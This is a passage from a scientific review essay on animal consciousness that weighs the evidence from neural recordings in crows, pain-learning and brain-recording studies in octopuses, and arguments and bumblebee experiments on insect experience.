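That explanation also makes a simpler reading attractive, in which the crows had to learn two answers and ended up with neurons for each. Wagener and Nieder suggest that reward during training may have created the "absent" neurons, and they place the signal at a stage after sensory processing. They also mention that units tuned to the number zero appear in an artificial neural network trained to recognise objects, so a neuron that responds to "nothing" is weak evidence of experience. The "absent" neurons look more like part of an answer than part of a perception, and the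 same may be true of the "present" neurons.

### Experience, decision or memory

This doubt is Gutfreund's main objection in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024). He accepts that activity in the NCL neurons predicts what the crows do. But he argues that the crows were deciding whether there was a square, and that an animal might make such a perceptual decision without feeling anything. He praises the late cue for separating the decision from the movement, but the neurons' activity could still reflect the decision rather than an experience.

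In every perceptual decision, the same evidence can lead to either choice. Neuroscientists have recorded activity that tracks such choices in other animals and other parts of the brain, including a region of the monkey midbrain, without claiming to have found a correlate of consciousness. Gutfreund adds that all animals make choices by combining noisy sensory information with their internal state, and that something in the brain must represent each choice. If representing a choice were enough to show consciousness, he says, all active behaviour would be a sign of it.

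Like any marker, these recordings are evidence of consciousness only to the extent that we would expect them more in a conscious crow than in an unconscious one. Any crow that can do this task, conscious or not, has to retain its answer for a 2.5-second delay, so some of its neurons must fire differently for "yes" and "no". Finding such neurons therefore adds little to the evidence from the bird's behaviour.

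The location and timing of the signal are more informative, because workspace theory predicts a late signal in a highly connected region. But a decision would probably also form late, after the brain had processed the brightness of the square, and in a region that links the senses to movement. I therefore expect both explanations to predict roughly what the team found.

Memory could also explain the neural activity that followed the crows' reports. In *Neural Correlates of Executive Control in the Avian Brain*, Rose and Colombo (2005) recorded from the NCL of pigeons that were cued to either remember or forget what they had just seen. Many neurons kept firing until the test after the cue to remember, but this sustained firing disappeared after the cue to forget, and the pigeons' performance dropped to chance. The crows also had something to remember during the delay, and most of the neurons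 that followed their reports did so in that period.

Attention could contribute too. *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* reports that NCL activity also reflects where a crow is attending. A crow may miss a faint square because its attention has wandered, and a neuron that tracks attention would then fire differently on those trials.

Memory and attention usually accompany experience in people, so interpreting the crows' brain activity as memory or attention doesn't count against their being conscious. But it does mean that the recordings could look the same whether or not the crows felt anything. Gutfreund notes that, according to the 2020 paper itself, it is unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness.

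Researchers accept the same kind of recording from monkeys, and Güntürkün argues that if such activity counts as a correlate of visual consciousness in primates, it should also count as one in crows. This is fair if we compare only the recordings. But most people who think monkeys are conscious also rely on how similar monkeys are to humans, and one of those similarities is the neocortex. The crow evidence is supposed to help settle whether having a neocortex matters for consciousness.

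Gutfreund would reject the evidence from monkeys as well. He thinks science can't determine which animals are conscious, because researchers can observe only behaviour and brain activity. If he is right, better experiments on crows would not help. But one can accept his criticism of this experiment without accepting that every possible experiment would fail the same way.

### What a test without reports would add

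Researchers could try to remove the decision and the memory with a no-report experiment, in which the animal doesn't have to respond and researchers infer what it perceives from another sign, such as its eye movements. Wagener and Nieder cite monkey experiments in which neural activity still changed with the animal's perception when it didn't have to report what it perceived.

If NCL neurons kept responding differently to seen and unseen squares when the crow had nothing to report or remember, explanations based on decision or memory would become much less plausible. If the difference disappeared, the NCL would seem more likely to be involved in reporting what the crow had seen, and any experience of the square would probably depend on other regions. Neither result would be conclusive, because a trained crow might keep making the decision out of habit, and researchers would still have to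 trust whatever sign of seeing they used in place of the report.

Ambiguous images would suit such an experiment because perception of them changes while the image stays the same. Pigeons seem to experience something similar. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe a 2000 study in which Vetter and colleagues showed flashing spots of light to pigeons. The spots can appear to move either horizontally or vertically. The pigeons indicated which movement they saw, and their answers alternated over time, as people's do.

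This is evidence that a pigeon's visual system produces one interpretation at a time and switches between them, but it is weaker evidence that the pigeon experiences either one. Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other could alternate in activity without any experience, and researchers have reported similar switching even in insects. The study also relied on the pigeons' reports. Recording from the NCL while a bird watched the spots without reporting what it saw would show whether NCL activity still switches, though researchers would need another way to tell when the perception had changed.

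Binocular rivalry and flash suppression are standard methods in research on human consciousness, but according to Maldarelli and Güntürkün, nobody has yet tested birds with either. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image and perception alternates between them. In flash suppression, an image that suddenly appears to one eye hides an image shown to the other.

Another approach is to find a task in which conscious and unconscious perception lead to opposite behaviour. Gutfreund describes one that Ben-Haim and colleagues gave to rhesus monkeys. A cue appeared on one side of a screen, and then a target always appeared on the other side. When the cue lasted 0.4 seconds, the monkeys learned to look the opposite way and found the target faster. When it lasted only 0.017 seconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People showed the same pattern and reported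 seeing the long cue but not the short one.

Gutfreund objects that using human reports to interpret the monkeys' behaviour assumes that similar behaviour comes with similar experience. The test does rely on that assumption, but it is still more demanding than the crow task. In the crow task, an unconscious animal could hold on to an answer for 2.5 seconds, whereas in the monkey test the short cue shows what perception without awareness does, at least in people. Running the monkey test on crows would show whether they have a similar divide.

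### Layers in the sensory areas

The crow paper appeared in *Science* alongside a study that complicates its conclusion about anatomy. Martin Stacho, Güntürkün and their colleagues examined areas for sight and hearing in brain samples from pigeons and barn owls, using polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres and a stain to trace nerve cells. As *Scientific American* reported, they found layers and columns with horizontal and vertical connections, much like those of the neocortex. Stacho thinks the sensory forebrain is organised this way in most, if not all, birds.

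Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest why sensory areas in particular might have layers. Signals from the eye arrive as a map, in which neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring points in the brain. The brain has to analyse each point for edges, brightness, colour and so on. An efficient way to do this is to keep the map as a flat sheet and stack further sheets on top, with small repeated circuits running between them. The NCL doesn't need to preserve such a map and has no layers. Maldarelli and Güntürkün infer that layers help with sensory processing, but that conscious processing can happen without them.

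That inference holds only if the crow's experience arises at least partly in the NCL. According to workspace theory, it probably does. On recurrent processing theory, the crow might need the NCL only to remember and report the square. Its experience of the square could then arise entirely in tissue with layers and columns, and the NCL recordings would not be evidence about whether experience needs that structure. Güntürkün himself concluded in 2021 that, after this discovery, researchers probably cannot rule out cortex-like tissue as the source of the computations behind consciousness.

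Switching off the NCL would not easily show whether a crow needs it to see the square or only to report it, because the crow's behaviour could be the same in both cases. Maldarelli and Güntürkün propose using optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, to turn feedback on and off. They think bird brains meet the recurrent theory's anatomical requirements, since both the visual areas and the NCL have feedback connections, but they say that only an experiment like this could show that the feedback contributes to awareness.

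### The pigeon's connection map

Layers may matter less than the pattern of connections between regions. In 2013 Shanahan, Güntürkün and colleagues published a map of the connections in the pigeon forebrain and analysed it as a network. They found clusters of specialised regions linked through a few hubs: the NCL, two parts of the arcopallium, the area parahippocampalis and the area corticoidea dorsolateralis. The hubs connect densely with one another and with the specialised regions. Nieder describes the network as "small-world", meaning that neighbouring regions are tightly connected and a signal can get from any region to any other in a few steps. Networks in the mammalian neocortex have the same features.

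A workspace needs this kind of wiring, and Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that birds largely meet the theory's requirements. But the map comes from pigeons, while the neural recordings come from crows. The map also shows only which regions can send signals to one another, not whether they broadcast a particular piece of information when the bird sees something. Nieder says that testing this will require recording from many sites at once. If workspace theory is right, a faint square should activate a crow's early visual areas whether or not the crow sees it, but should activate the NCL only when the crow sees it. So far, the evidence on awareness in crows comes only from the NCL.

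The results don't favour one theory over another. In 2025, Maldarelli and Güntürkün found that workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory could each explain the recordings, and that stronger conclusions need many more studies. Under workspace theory, the NCL activity would be a correlate of awareness. Under recurrent processing theory, it would be a sign of reportable awareness if feedback accompanied it, and under integrated information theory, it would be processing for the task.

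### Inherited or evolved twice

Birds and mammals could have inherited the similarities between their brains from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. Stacho thinks their last common ancestor had a pallium somewhere between the two modern forms, which became the layered neocortex in mammals and the ridge and hyperpallium in birds. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel goes further and argues that the whole pallium should count as equivalent in both groups, because it has similar developmental origins and connections. Nieder emphasises the differences in embryonic origin and cell type, and thinks the two groups evolved similar circuits separately.

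If Nieder is right that the circuits evolved independently, this supports the idea that consciousness does not depend on one ancestral region. But it could also mean that the circuits are hard to do without. Nieder writes that complex behaviour in both groups seems to require equivalent circuits, as someone who ties consciousness to a certain kind of circuit would expect. If the circuits were inherited instead, crows and humans differ even less in the respects that matter on that view.

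Maldarelli and Güntürkün also describe a proposal by Zacks and Jablonka, who suggest that the workspace in early vertebrates was the counterpart of the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories in mammals. They suggest that other regions later took over the role, including the prefrontal cortex in mammals. If they are right, the same function moved from one part of the brain to another, which would favour function over region. The proposal rests on comparing the anatomy of living animals, because nobody can record brain activity from an early vertebrate.

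Nieder thinks that consciousness probably evolved separately in birds and mammals. If their common ancestor had been conscious, he argues, all living reptiles should be conscious too, and no study has clearly shown behavioural signs of consciousness in reptiles, such as explicit working memory. He calls separate origins the more parsimonious explanation. This is true if most reptiles are not conscious, because a single origin would then require several groups of reptiles to have lost the capacity. If most reptiles are conscious, a single origin is simpler. The lack of clear signs is weak evidence that reptiles are not conscious unless researchers have looked for such signs as carefully as they have in crows.

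## Octopuses: a large nervous system spread through the arms

Octopuses could provide a stronger test than crows because they are much more distant relatives of humans. Their nervous system is also unlike any vertebrate's, with most of its neurons in the arms. But recording from an octopus's brain is hard, and researchers know much less about what happens there than in a crow's brain when the animal perceives something.

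### The brain and the arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, according to Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Cephalopod Behavior*. In *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), Schnell, Browning and colleagues give estimates for the main parts, which add up to slightly less:

| Part | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Nerve cords of the eight arms | about 300 million |
| Optic lobes, which process vision | about 130 million |
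| Central brain | about 40 million |

The central brain surrounds the oesophagus and has around 30 lobes. The lobes below the oesophagus mainly control movement, including arm movement. Those above it include higher centres for movement and the centres for learning and memory. One of these, the vertical lobe, contains about 25 million of the central brain's 40 million neurons. The vertical lobe and the neighbouring frontal lobes receive signals from the eyes, arms, mouth and mantle (the sac that holds the organs). Octopuses with damage to these lobes do badly on long-term learning tasks, such as telling two objects apart by sight, but otherwise behave much as before.

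Nothing in the octopus brain looks like a cortex or a thalamus, so researchers match its parts to vertebrate ones by function. Schnell and colleagues describe a proposal that the frontal and vertical lobes serve the functions of the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala, and that the lower brain is roughly equivalent to the spinal cord. Ponte and colleagues instead compare the lower brain to the thalamus, because it relays signals from the body to the higher lobes. These comparisons are loose, since the same tissue can be matched to either the spinal cord or the thalamus. Saying that an octopus has an analogue of the cortex means little more than that one region combines many inputs and uses them in learning.

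Octopus brains resemble mammal brains more closely in their circuits than in their overall anatomy. Hochner and colleagues, cited by Schnell and colleagues, concluded from electrical recordings that cephalopods and mammals had separately evolved similar networks for learning and memory, with similar ways of changing the strength of connections between neurons. Despite its strange anatomy, the octopus is therefore a less decisive test of whether consciousness can arise from different circuits.

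The arms have no close counterpart in vertebrates. Only about 140,000 sensory neurons carry information from them to the central brain, roughly one for every 2,000 neurons in the arms. Clusters of neurons along the way condense this information, and nobody knows exactly what they leave out. The arms also handle much of the detail in carrying out the brain's commands. Hague and colleagues found that even a severed arm pulls away from a pinch or acid, but not from a gentle touch.

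### Learning to avoid a place

Since a severed arm can withdraw from acid, withdrawal is a poor sign that an octopus feels pain. Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, tested for something more demanding, which was whether octopuses would learn to avoid a place where they had been in pain. The animals were pygmy octopuses with bodies about 14 mm long. The tank had a chamber at each end, one with spotted walls and one with striped walls. The first experiment went like this:

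1. Each octopus explored the tank for 15 minutes, and Crook noted which chamber it preferred.
2. The next day, Crook sedated the octopus, injected salt water into one arm and, after it had recovered, confined it in the chamber it liked less for 20 minutes.
3. Crook then sedated it again and injected a neighbouring arm with either dilute acetic acid or more salt water. After recovering, it spent 20 minutes in the chamber it had preferred.
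4. Five to six hours later, it explored the whole tank again.

The eight octopuses injected with acid afterwards avoided the chamber they had originally preferred, while the seven injected with only salt water did not change their preference. Crook sedated the octopuses, injected them outside the chambers, and waited 15 minutes after each one recovered before confining it to a chamber. The octopuses must therefore have associated the chamber with some lasting effect of the acid, which Crook interprets as ongoing pain.

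In a second experiment, Crook injected octopuses with acid before putting them in their preferred chamber. Crook later injected the same spot with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and put them in the other chamber. When they could choose again, they preferred the chamber they had entered after the lidocaine. Octopuses that had received salt water instead of acid showed no such preference, so lidocaine did not seem to be rewarding in itself.

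Schnell and colleagues point out that this experiment lacked an important control, a group given acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. An octopus that has learned to avoid one end of a tank will probably spend more time at the other end, even if nothing good happened there. The result therefore fits the idea that octopuses value pain relief, but avoidance of the acid chamber alone could also explain it.

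The octopuses received lidocaine more than an hour after the acid, so it could have relieved their pain only if the pain had lasted that long, which is also uncertain. Crook recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain and found that acid set off activity lasting more than 30 minutes, which lidocaine quickly stopped. She made these recordings in the arms of dead octopuses after removing the head. They show that the arms send a lasting signal towards the brain, but not how a living brain would respond to it.

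All the octopuses injected with acid groomed the site with their beaks throughout the 20 minutes of confinement, and each removed a small patch of skin. Octopuses also groom after pinches and cuts, but researchers had not seen them remove skin. Crook suggests that the skin removal evolved to let venom out after a sting. If so, the octopus's response depends on the kind of injury as well as its location.

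Together, these results are good evidence that octopuses learn from a lasting bad state and not just from the moment of injury. They do not settle whether octopuses feel that state, because a nervous system could mark a place as bad and steer the animal away from it without the animal feeling anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) similarly consider Crook's findings consistent with pain that feels bad, but say that the findings do not directly establish a feeling or explain how the brain combines signals from the arms.

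### How strong the behavioural case is

Schnell and colleagues reviewed more than 120 studies to assess cephalopods against eight criteria for sentience, which they define as the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Four criteria concern the nervous system, such as whether it has nociceptors and whether these connect to regions that integrate information, and the other four concern behaviour. They have high or very high confidence that octopuses meet six of the eight.

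The evidence is weaker on two points: whether octopuses value pain relief and whether they weigh harm against reward. The evidence for the first rests on Crook's second experiment. On the second, octopuses will attack hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones, then give up after repeated stings. This could be a trade-off between food and pain, but it could also be simple learned avoidance. A better test would vary the reward, as the shell experiment did, to see whether octopuses accept more stings for better food. Schnell and colleagues found no study of such trade-offs in cephalopods that had suitable controls.

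The criteria overlap, so meeting six of the eight provides fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. For example, an octopus can learn from an injury only if it has nociceptors and some connection between them and its brain. That connection is partly an inference. Recordings show that injury signals reach the nerves leading into the brain, but nobody has directly traced them to the vertical lobe.

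We also know little about how an octopus's brain represents good and bad. Mallatt and Feinberg reported in 2021 that researchers had found circuits for this in vertebrates and arthropods but had not looked for them in cephalopods. In 2022, Stern-Mentch and colleagues mapped many chemical signals in the vertical lobe, some of which probably carry information about reward and punishment. Researchers could look for the circuits there, but the map does not show what the signals do when an octopus is hurt.

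### Recordings from moving and sleeping octopuses

Recording from an octopus's brain is difficult because the animal has no skull to hold an electrode in place and can reach any part of its body to pull off equipment. In *Recording electrical activity from the brain of behaving octopus*, Gutnick, Neef and colleagues (2023) solved this by putting a small data logger inside the animal's body and running electrodes to the brain's learning and memory centres. They recorded up to 12 hours of activity from freely moving octopuses and matched it to video. The study used three animals, according to Science News' *Scientists have now recorded brain waves from freely moving octopuses*.

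Several patterns of brain activity appeared in all the octopuses studied. Some resembled activity in mammalian brains, but others did not, including bursts of large, slow waves at about two cycles per second, which Gutnick and colleagues say nobody had reported before. A statement from the University of Göttingen (2023) describes slow, strong oscillations that last many seconds and have no known function.

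The study's main achievement is its method. The study does not show which activity, if any, goes with perceiving something. Unlike the crows, Gutnick's octopuses had no stimulus to report, so there were no seen and unseen trials to compare. The mammal-like patterns are also weak evidence of experience, since networks of neurons might produce similar waves for unrelated reasons.

A closer equivalent to the crow experiment looks possible in principle. Octopuses readily learn to choose between objects by sight, and researchers can now record their neural activity as they move. Researchers could train an octopus, like the crows, to report a faint stimulus after a late cue, though even a clear result would be open to the same doubts about decision and memory.

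Pophale, Shimizu and colleagues (2023), in *Wake-like skin patterning and neural activity during octopus sleep*, found that octopuses have a quiet stage of sleep and a second stage in which both their skin patterns and their recorded brain activity resemble those of a waking octopus. Many vertebrates also have two stages, alternating between slow-wave sleep, when neurons fire in synchrony, and rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when brain activity looks more like waking.

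The study found that brain activity in sleeping octopuses can resemble activity in waking ones. This makes it more plausible that octopuses dream, as people often do in REM sleep, only if waking octopuses are conscious. Even then, the resemblance would not prove that they dream. The study is better evidence that two very different kinds of brain evolved a similar organisation of sleep.

### One subject or several

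Because so much processing happens in the arms, it is unclear whether an octopus would have one stream of experience. It might be a single subject whose experience depends on the central brain, with the arms working unconsciously. It might contain several subjects, one in the brain and others in the arms. Or it might be partly unified, so that some experiences belong to the whole animal and others stay within an arm.

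The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante doubts that octopus consciousness forms a single field. As Ponte and colleagues explain, she starts from the idea that the structure of an animal's consciousness matches that of its nervous system. An octopus's nervous system is split between a brain and eight arms that can control much of their own movement. If the two structures do match, its consciousness may be divided too, and might resemble a community of minds.

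Ponte and colleagues think the idea of a single conscious field is too simple to apply to species with such different bodies. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and others, they argue that we can understand an octopus's experience only by studying how its body, senses and nervous system let it interact with its surroundings and integrate what it takes in. On this approach, we have to find out how much the arms and brain work together to know how many conscious subjects an octopus contains, because we can't tell from anatomy alone.

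The behaviour of severed arms is weak evidence that an octopus contains several conscious subjects. Like the movements of the decapitated frog, it may be unconscious. In humans, circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem coordinate walking without conscious control of each step. An arm could likewise process a great deal of information without experiencing anything. For it to be plausible that an arm is a separate subject, the arm would need to show some of the stronger signs of consciousness when it cannot rely on the brain.

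Some learning, however, depends on more than the neurons in the arms. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes experiments in which blinded octopuses used a single arm to tell two objects apart by touch. They got food for choosing one and a mild electric shock for choosing the other. Within a few trials they pushed the second object away. After surgeons removed the upper part of the brain, octopuses kept accepting that object despite the shocks. The arms still had their own neurons and their connections to the lower brain, but these were not enough for the octopuses to learn what to reject.

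This shows that the upper brain is necessary for that kind of learning. It does not show that pain arises there, because an octopus that cannot learn might still feel each shock. Still, anyone who thinks octopuses are conscious because of how they learn from harm has a reason to think that their consciousness arises in the central brain, or at least involves it.

Other experiments show information moving between parts of the body. Common octopuses can combine what an arm feels with what their eyes see to guide the arm through a maze. The arm cannot do this alone because the visual information has to come from the brain. Alupay and colleagues crushed part of one arm in five octopuses of another species, and three of them later wrapped their uninjured arms around the wound. This is weaker evidence of central control because a ring of nerve tissue connects the arms directly, and some of the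 coordination might happen there.

The arms' independence therefore limits what the central brain has to integrate, but it does not show that the brain integrates nothing. The simplest interpretation is that an octopus is one subject whose arms handle many details unconsciously. Partial unity is much harder to rule out, because an arm could have simple experiences that never reach the brain or affect anything the whole octopus does, and no test of the whole animal's behaviour would reveal them.

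Whether an octopus has one mind or several makes no difference to the claim that consciousness does not need a neocortex, because octopuses don't have one. The question matters more for theories that say consciousness needs integration. If an arm could have experiences of its own, integration across the whole animal would not be necessary, and a much smaller network might be enough.

### What a conscious octopus would rule out

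If octopuses are conscious, more brain structures can be ruled out as necessary for consciousness than if only crows are, because octopuses lack the pallium and vertebrate brainstem that crows have. Merker's theory could then apply to all consciousness only if it were restated, much as Klein and Barron restated it for insects, as a claim about a function that other brain regions can perform.

If octopuses are conscious, that would rule out less about circuits. Their vertical lobe has some of the same kinds of connections as mammalian memory centres, and someone could argue that consciousness depends on those connections. To answer this argument, researchers would need to know which octopus circuits take part in experience, if any do, and they can't tell that from the recordings made so far.

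The octopus could support a stronger conclusion than the crow, but the evidence that it is conscious is mostly behavioural. Its learning and response to injury make consciousness a serious possibility. The brain recordings will add little to that case until researchers can connect them to what an octopus perceives or feels.

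## Insects: similar functions in a brain of about a million neurons or fewer

Researchers have only begun to record from the octopus's large brain, but they know a good deal about how the circuits in tiny insect brains work, especially in fruit flies and bees. Smithsonian Magazine's *Do Insects Have Consciousness?* puts an insect brain at about a million neurons and the average human brain at 86 billion. The philosopher Colin Klein told the magazine that he used to think of insects as collections of reflexes that were "dark inside", but changed his mind after going through the research with Andrew Barron, who studies honeybees.

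Klein and Barron base their case for insect consciousness more on what the insect brain does than on how insects behave. Their case is therefore a direct test of the idea that consciousness depends on brain functions.

### The central complex and the mushroom bodies

According to Klein and Barron, the only regions of the insect brain that combine information from several senses are the pair of mushroom bodies and the central complex, which lies between them.

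The central complex keeps an insect on course. To do this, the brain has to tell whether the image on the insect's eyes shifted because the insect turned or because a gust of wind turned it. When the brain sends a command to turn, it uses a copy of that command to cancel the shift that the turn should cause, so any remaining shift must come from outside. The central complex also tracks the insect's heading relative to an outside reference, even if the insect loses sight of that reference for a while.

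The mushroom bodies are centres for learning. Small groups of cells send them reward and punishment signals, which change the strength of their connections so that a smell or colour becomes attractive or repellent. Other cells adjust the result to the insect's needs. For example, a smell that a fly has learned to associate with food attracts it only when it is hungry. This learning then influences whether the central complex steers the insect towards an object or away from it.

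### Barron and Klein's argument

Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, started from Merker's proposal that human experience arises in the upper brainstem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain and nearby structures build a single model of the moving body in its world, and this is enough for basic experience.
2. The insect brain does the same job with different structures.
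3. So insects have basic experience.

They use "basic experience" to mean phenomenal consciousness. They also use "midbrain" loosely, to include the basal ganglia and the diencephalon, which contains the thalamus.

The argument drew 19 commentaries in its first round. Klein and Barron (2016) reply in *Insect consciousness* by distinguishing the capacity to experience anything at all from the contents of experience, such as colours and sounds. They claim only that the midbrain structures provide the capacity. The human cortex shapes the contents, so damage to it can remove a whole category of experience, such as sight, and leave the person conscious.

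### Is the midbrain enough?

Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016), in *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*, question whether the vertebrate midbrain is enough for experience and whether it combines information from the senses into a representation that drives behaviour. Barron and Klein's evidence that the midbrain is enough includes the children with hydranencephaly and studies of people waking from anaesthesia.

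In one of these, Långsjö and colleagues scanned people's brains as they regained consciousness and found that structures below the cortex became active again while most of the cortex was still quiet. But Allen-Hermanson points out in *Is cortex unnecessary?* (2016) that a few areas of cortex were active too, including the anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Långsjö and colleagues counted these areas among the minimum needed for a conscious state to emerge. Structures below the cortex might therefore support consciousness without being enough for it.

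Klein and Barron reply that very little of the cortex was active apart from the anterior cingulate, and that people can lose this region and stay conscious. Damage on one side usually disturbs emotion, while damage on both sides can leave patients unmoving and mute, but there is substantial evidence that these patients remain conscious. This is a good reason to think the anterior cingulate is not essential for consciousness, but it does not show that someone could be conscious with no working cortex, because these patients still had the rest of theirs.

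It is also unclear when the people in the anaesthesia study became conscious. The researchers counted them as conscious once they opened their eyes on command, but Birch notes in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that unconscious people sometimes respond to simple spoken commands.

Surgery on animals provides evidence against the premise. Barron and Klein compare the central complex to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps animals turn towards things they see. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* reports that removing the colliculus from rodents and primates has only modest effects on their vision, while damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. Barron and Klein could answer that blindness is a loss of content, and that the capacity for experience doesn't depend on the colliculus alone. But that answer makes their premise very hard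 to test. Only an injury that abolished all experience would count for or against it, and patients with such injuries cannot report whether they feel anything.

Klein and Barron also take seriously Mallatt and Feinberg's suggestion that the cortex took over functions that older structures once performed. A mammal might then need its cortex to be conscious even though its distant ancestors were conscious without one. If so, brain damage in people is weak evidence about animals that never had a cortex, but it can't support Barron and Klein's first premise either.

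Birch argues more generally that the easier a condition is for an insect to meet, the weaker the evidence that meeting it is enough for consciousness. A healthy human brain with a working global workspace is very probably enough, because people with such brains can report their experiences. But no other animal has the full human network, and it is unclear from workspace theory which parts an animal could lack and still be conscious. Merker's theory requires much less, so it can apply to insects, but the human evidence for it comes from people who cannot report what they experience.

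### Does the insect brain do the same job?

Allen-Hermanson leaves the second premise to others and hopes that Barron and Klein can defend it. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that insects lack the functions that matter. It proposes that the brain feels pain only if it can predict its own processing, which requires three levels of circuit:

1. A sensory pathway carries signals of injury and produces a response.
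2. A second circuit receives a copy of the same signals and predicts that response. It corrects itself when the prediction is wrong.
3. A third circuit, which also receives information from the rest of the brain, predicts the output of the second and broadcasts its prediction widely.

On this account, the animal becomes conscious of the injury only at the third level. The paper concludes that the fruit fly's brain lacks the connections this arrangement requires, and that flies and insects with similar brains therefore cannot feel pain. It acknowledges that the model may be deficient and that knowledge of insect wiring may be incomplete.

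The conclusion about flies depends on the claim that experience requires a brain to monitor itself in this way. In 2016, Klein and Barron objected to a similar proposal by Key. If monitoring just means feedback from later stages to earlier ones, or summaries of what the senses detect, they replied that insects have both. If it means that one part of the brain tracks the activity of another, they doubted that this explains experience. The three-level proposal is more exact than either of these, so their reply does not fully answer it. But supporting the proposal would require evidence that people lose all feeling when only the third level fails.

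*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that researchers must compare brains by their information-processing tasks, not by whether they have similar regions. Klein and Barron also want to compare what brains compute, but they disagree with the paper about which tasks produce experience.

### Functions without experience

Allen-Hermanson has suggested that bees may be "natural zombies", creatures that perceive, learn and decide without experiencing anything. Birch says opponents of insect consciousness often argue that engineers could design a robot to do whatever an insect does, and that we wouldn't think the robot was conscious. Adamo, who doubts that the midbrain functions are enough for consciousness, asks what a robot would gain from feeling pain.

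Klein and Barron answer that pain does more than trigger a reflex, because it lets an animal weigh an injury against its other needs. This explains why weighing an injury is useful, but a robot could also assign damage a negative value and compare it with the benefit of continuing. The blog post *Pondering “consciousness”* raises this problem for a group of recent proposals, including those of Klein and Barron and of Chittka. It argues that these proposals say feeling serves functions such as selecting actions, but don't explain why an animal must feel anything to perform them.

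This objection is hard to answer, but it applies to people too. We could describe everything a human brain does without mentioning experience, yet people are conscious. So the objection gives no special reason to doubt that insects are conscious. But it does mean that finding a useful function in an insect brain is not enough to show that the insect feels something.

Some critics place the burden of proof on those who think insects are conscious. They can appeal to Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. Klein and Barron respond that this appeal assumes experience is a higher process. If experience is ancient and widespread, as they think, the rule gives no reason to deny it to a bee.

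Allen-Hermanson also uses their second premise against them. The midbrain is intact in people with blindsight, so if the insect brain works like a midbrain, all insect vision may be like blindsight. Klein and Barron reply with their distinction between capacity and contents, and stay neutral on whether structures below the cortex can produce any particular visual experience in humans. This neutrality is a difficulty for their argument about insects, because a person with blindsight still has plenty of cortex to supply other experiences, but an insect has no cortex, so the structures that Barron and Klein compare to the midbrain would have to supply everything it experiences.

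### What bees can do

In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review evidence on emotion, attention, prediction, sleep and the distinction between self and other. They say that formal certainty about consciousness in insects is still impossible. Several of the best-known experiments used bumblebees.

#### Recognising a shape with another sense

Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020), in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, trained bees to tell cubes from spheres by pairing only one of the shapes with sugar. Some bees learned in the light but could not touch the objects, and others learned by touch in the dark. Each group could still tell the shapes apart when tested with only the other sense.

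The bees must have stored information about the shapes that both sight and touch could use. This is related to cross-modal learning, one of Birch's proposed markers, although his example is linking different stimuli, and Solvi's bees recognised the same object through two senses. If bees have no conscious experience, the best explanation is that their brains convert sight and touch into a common code for features such as edges and curves. A match in that code would be enough to choose the right object, whether or not the bee had a mental image of it.

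#### Trading heat against sugar

Gibbons and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, offered bees colour-marked feeders that were either unheated or heated to a harmful 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones were rich in sugar. As the sugar solution in the unheated feeders became weaker, the bees fed more from the hot ones.

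The experiment varied the reward while keeping the harm the same, which researchers have not done with octopuses. As with the hermit crabs and their shells, a simple reflex cannot explain the result. The bees also used learned colours to decide where to feed, so the brain must have been involved.

However, simple addition could produce the same choices. Suppose a bee's brain gives each feeder a value:

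value = benefit of the sugar − cost of the heat

The bee chooses the feeder with the highest value. If the sugar at the unheated feeders gets weaker, their value falls, and eventually the bee chooses a heated one. It could make this calculation without consciously feeling the heat or tasting the sugar. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bees weigh harm against reward, but much weaker evidence that they feel pain.

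#### Rolling balls

In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona and colleagues gave 45 bees a clear path to a feeding area, with small wooden balls on either side. Moving a ball earned the bees nothing, but they left the path to roll the balls, and individual bees did so between 1 and 117 times. In a second experiment, 42 other bees learned that a chamber of one colour held balls and a chamber of another colour did not. When they later chose between the two colours with no balls in either chamber, they preferred the colour that had been paired with balls.

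The preference suggests that access to the balls was rewarding in the sense that bees learned to return to it, but this doesn't show that they enjoyed rolling them. Young bees might benefit from practising movements they will need for handling flowers, and evolution could have produced a brain that reinforces such practice without any enjoyment.

#### Declining a difficult choice

In an experiment that Klein and Barron describe, Perry and Barron (2013) tested whether bees respond to their own uncertainty. Honeybees chose between visual patterns, receiving a reward for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one, but they could also leave without choosing. Bees that could leave did better overall, especially when the patterns were hard to tell apart, which suggests that they left when they were likely to be wrong.

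When a vertebrate opts out of a difficult choice, some researchers treat this as a sign that it monitors its own knowledge. Barron and Perry offer the simpler explanation that a bee leaves by default when neither pattern attracts it more than the other. The bee's brain would then not need to represent uncertainty.

#### How much the experiments add

The four results are more impressive than learned avoidance, which Birch notes also occurs in the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, and even in rat spinal cords cut off from the brain. Bees combine several flexible abilities in one small brain, and explaining each away separately becomes less convincing as the list grows. But each of these explanations describes a plausible computation that doesn't involve feeling, and the results of another behavioural experiment could be explained the same way. Klein and Barron themselves think that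 no behavioural test will be enough on its own, and want researchers to study how the insect brain produces the behaviour.

### Phenomenal interface theory

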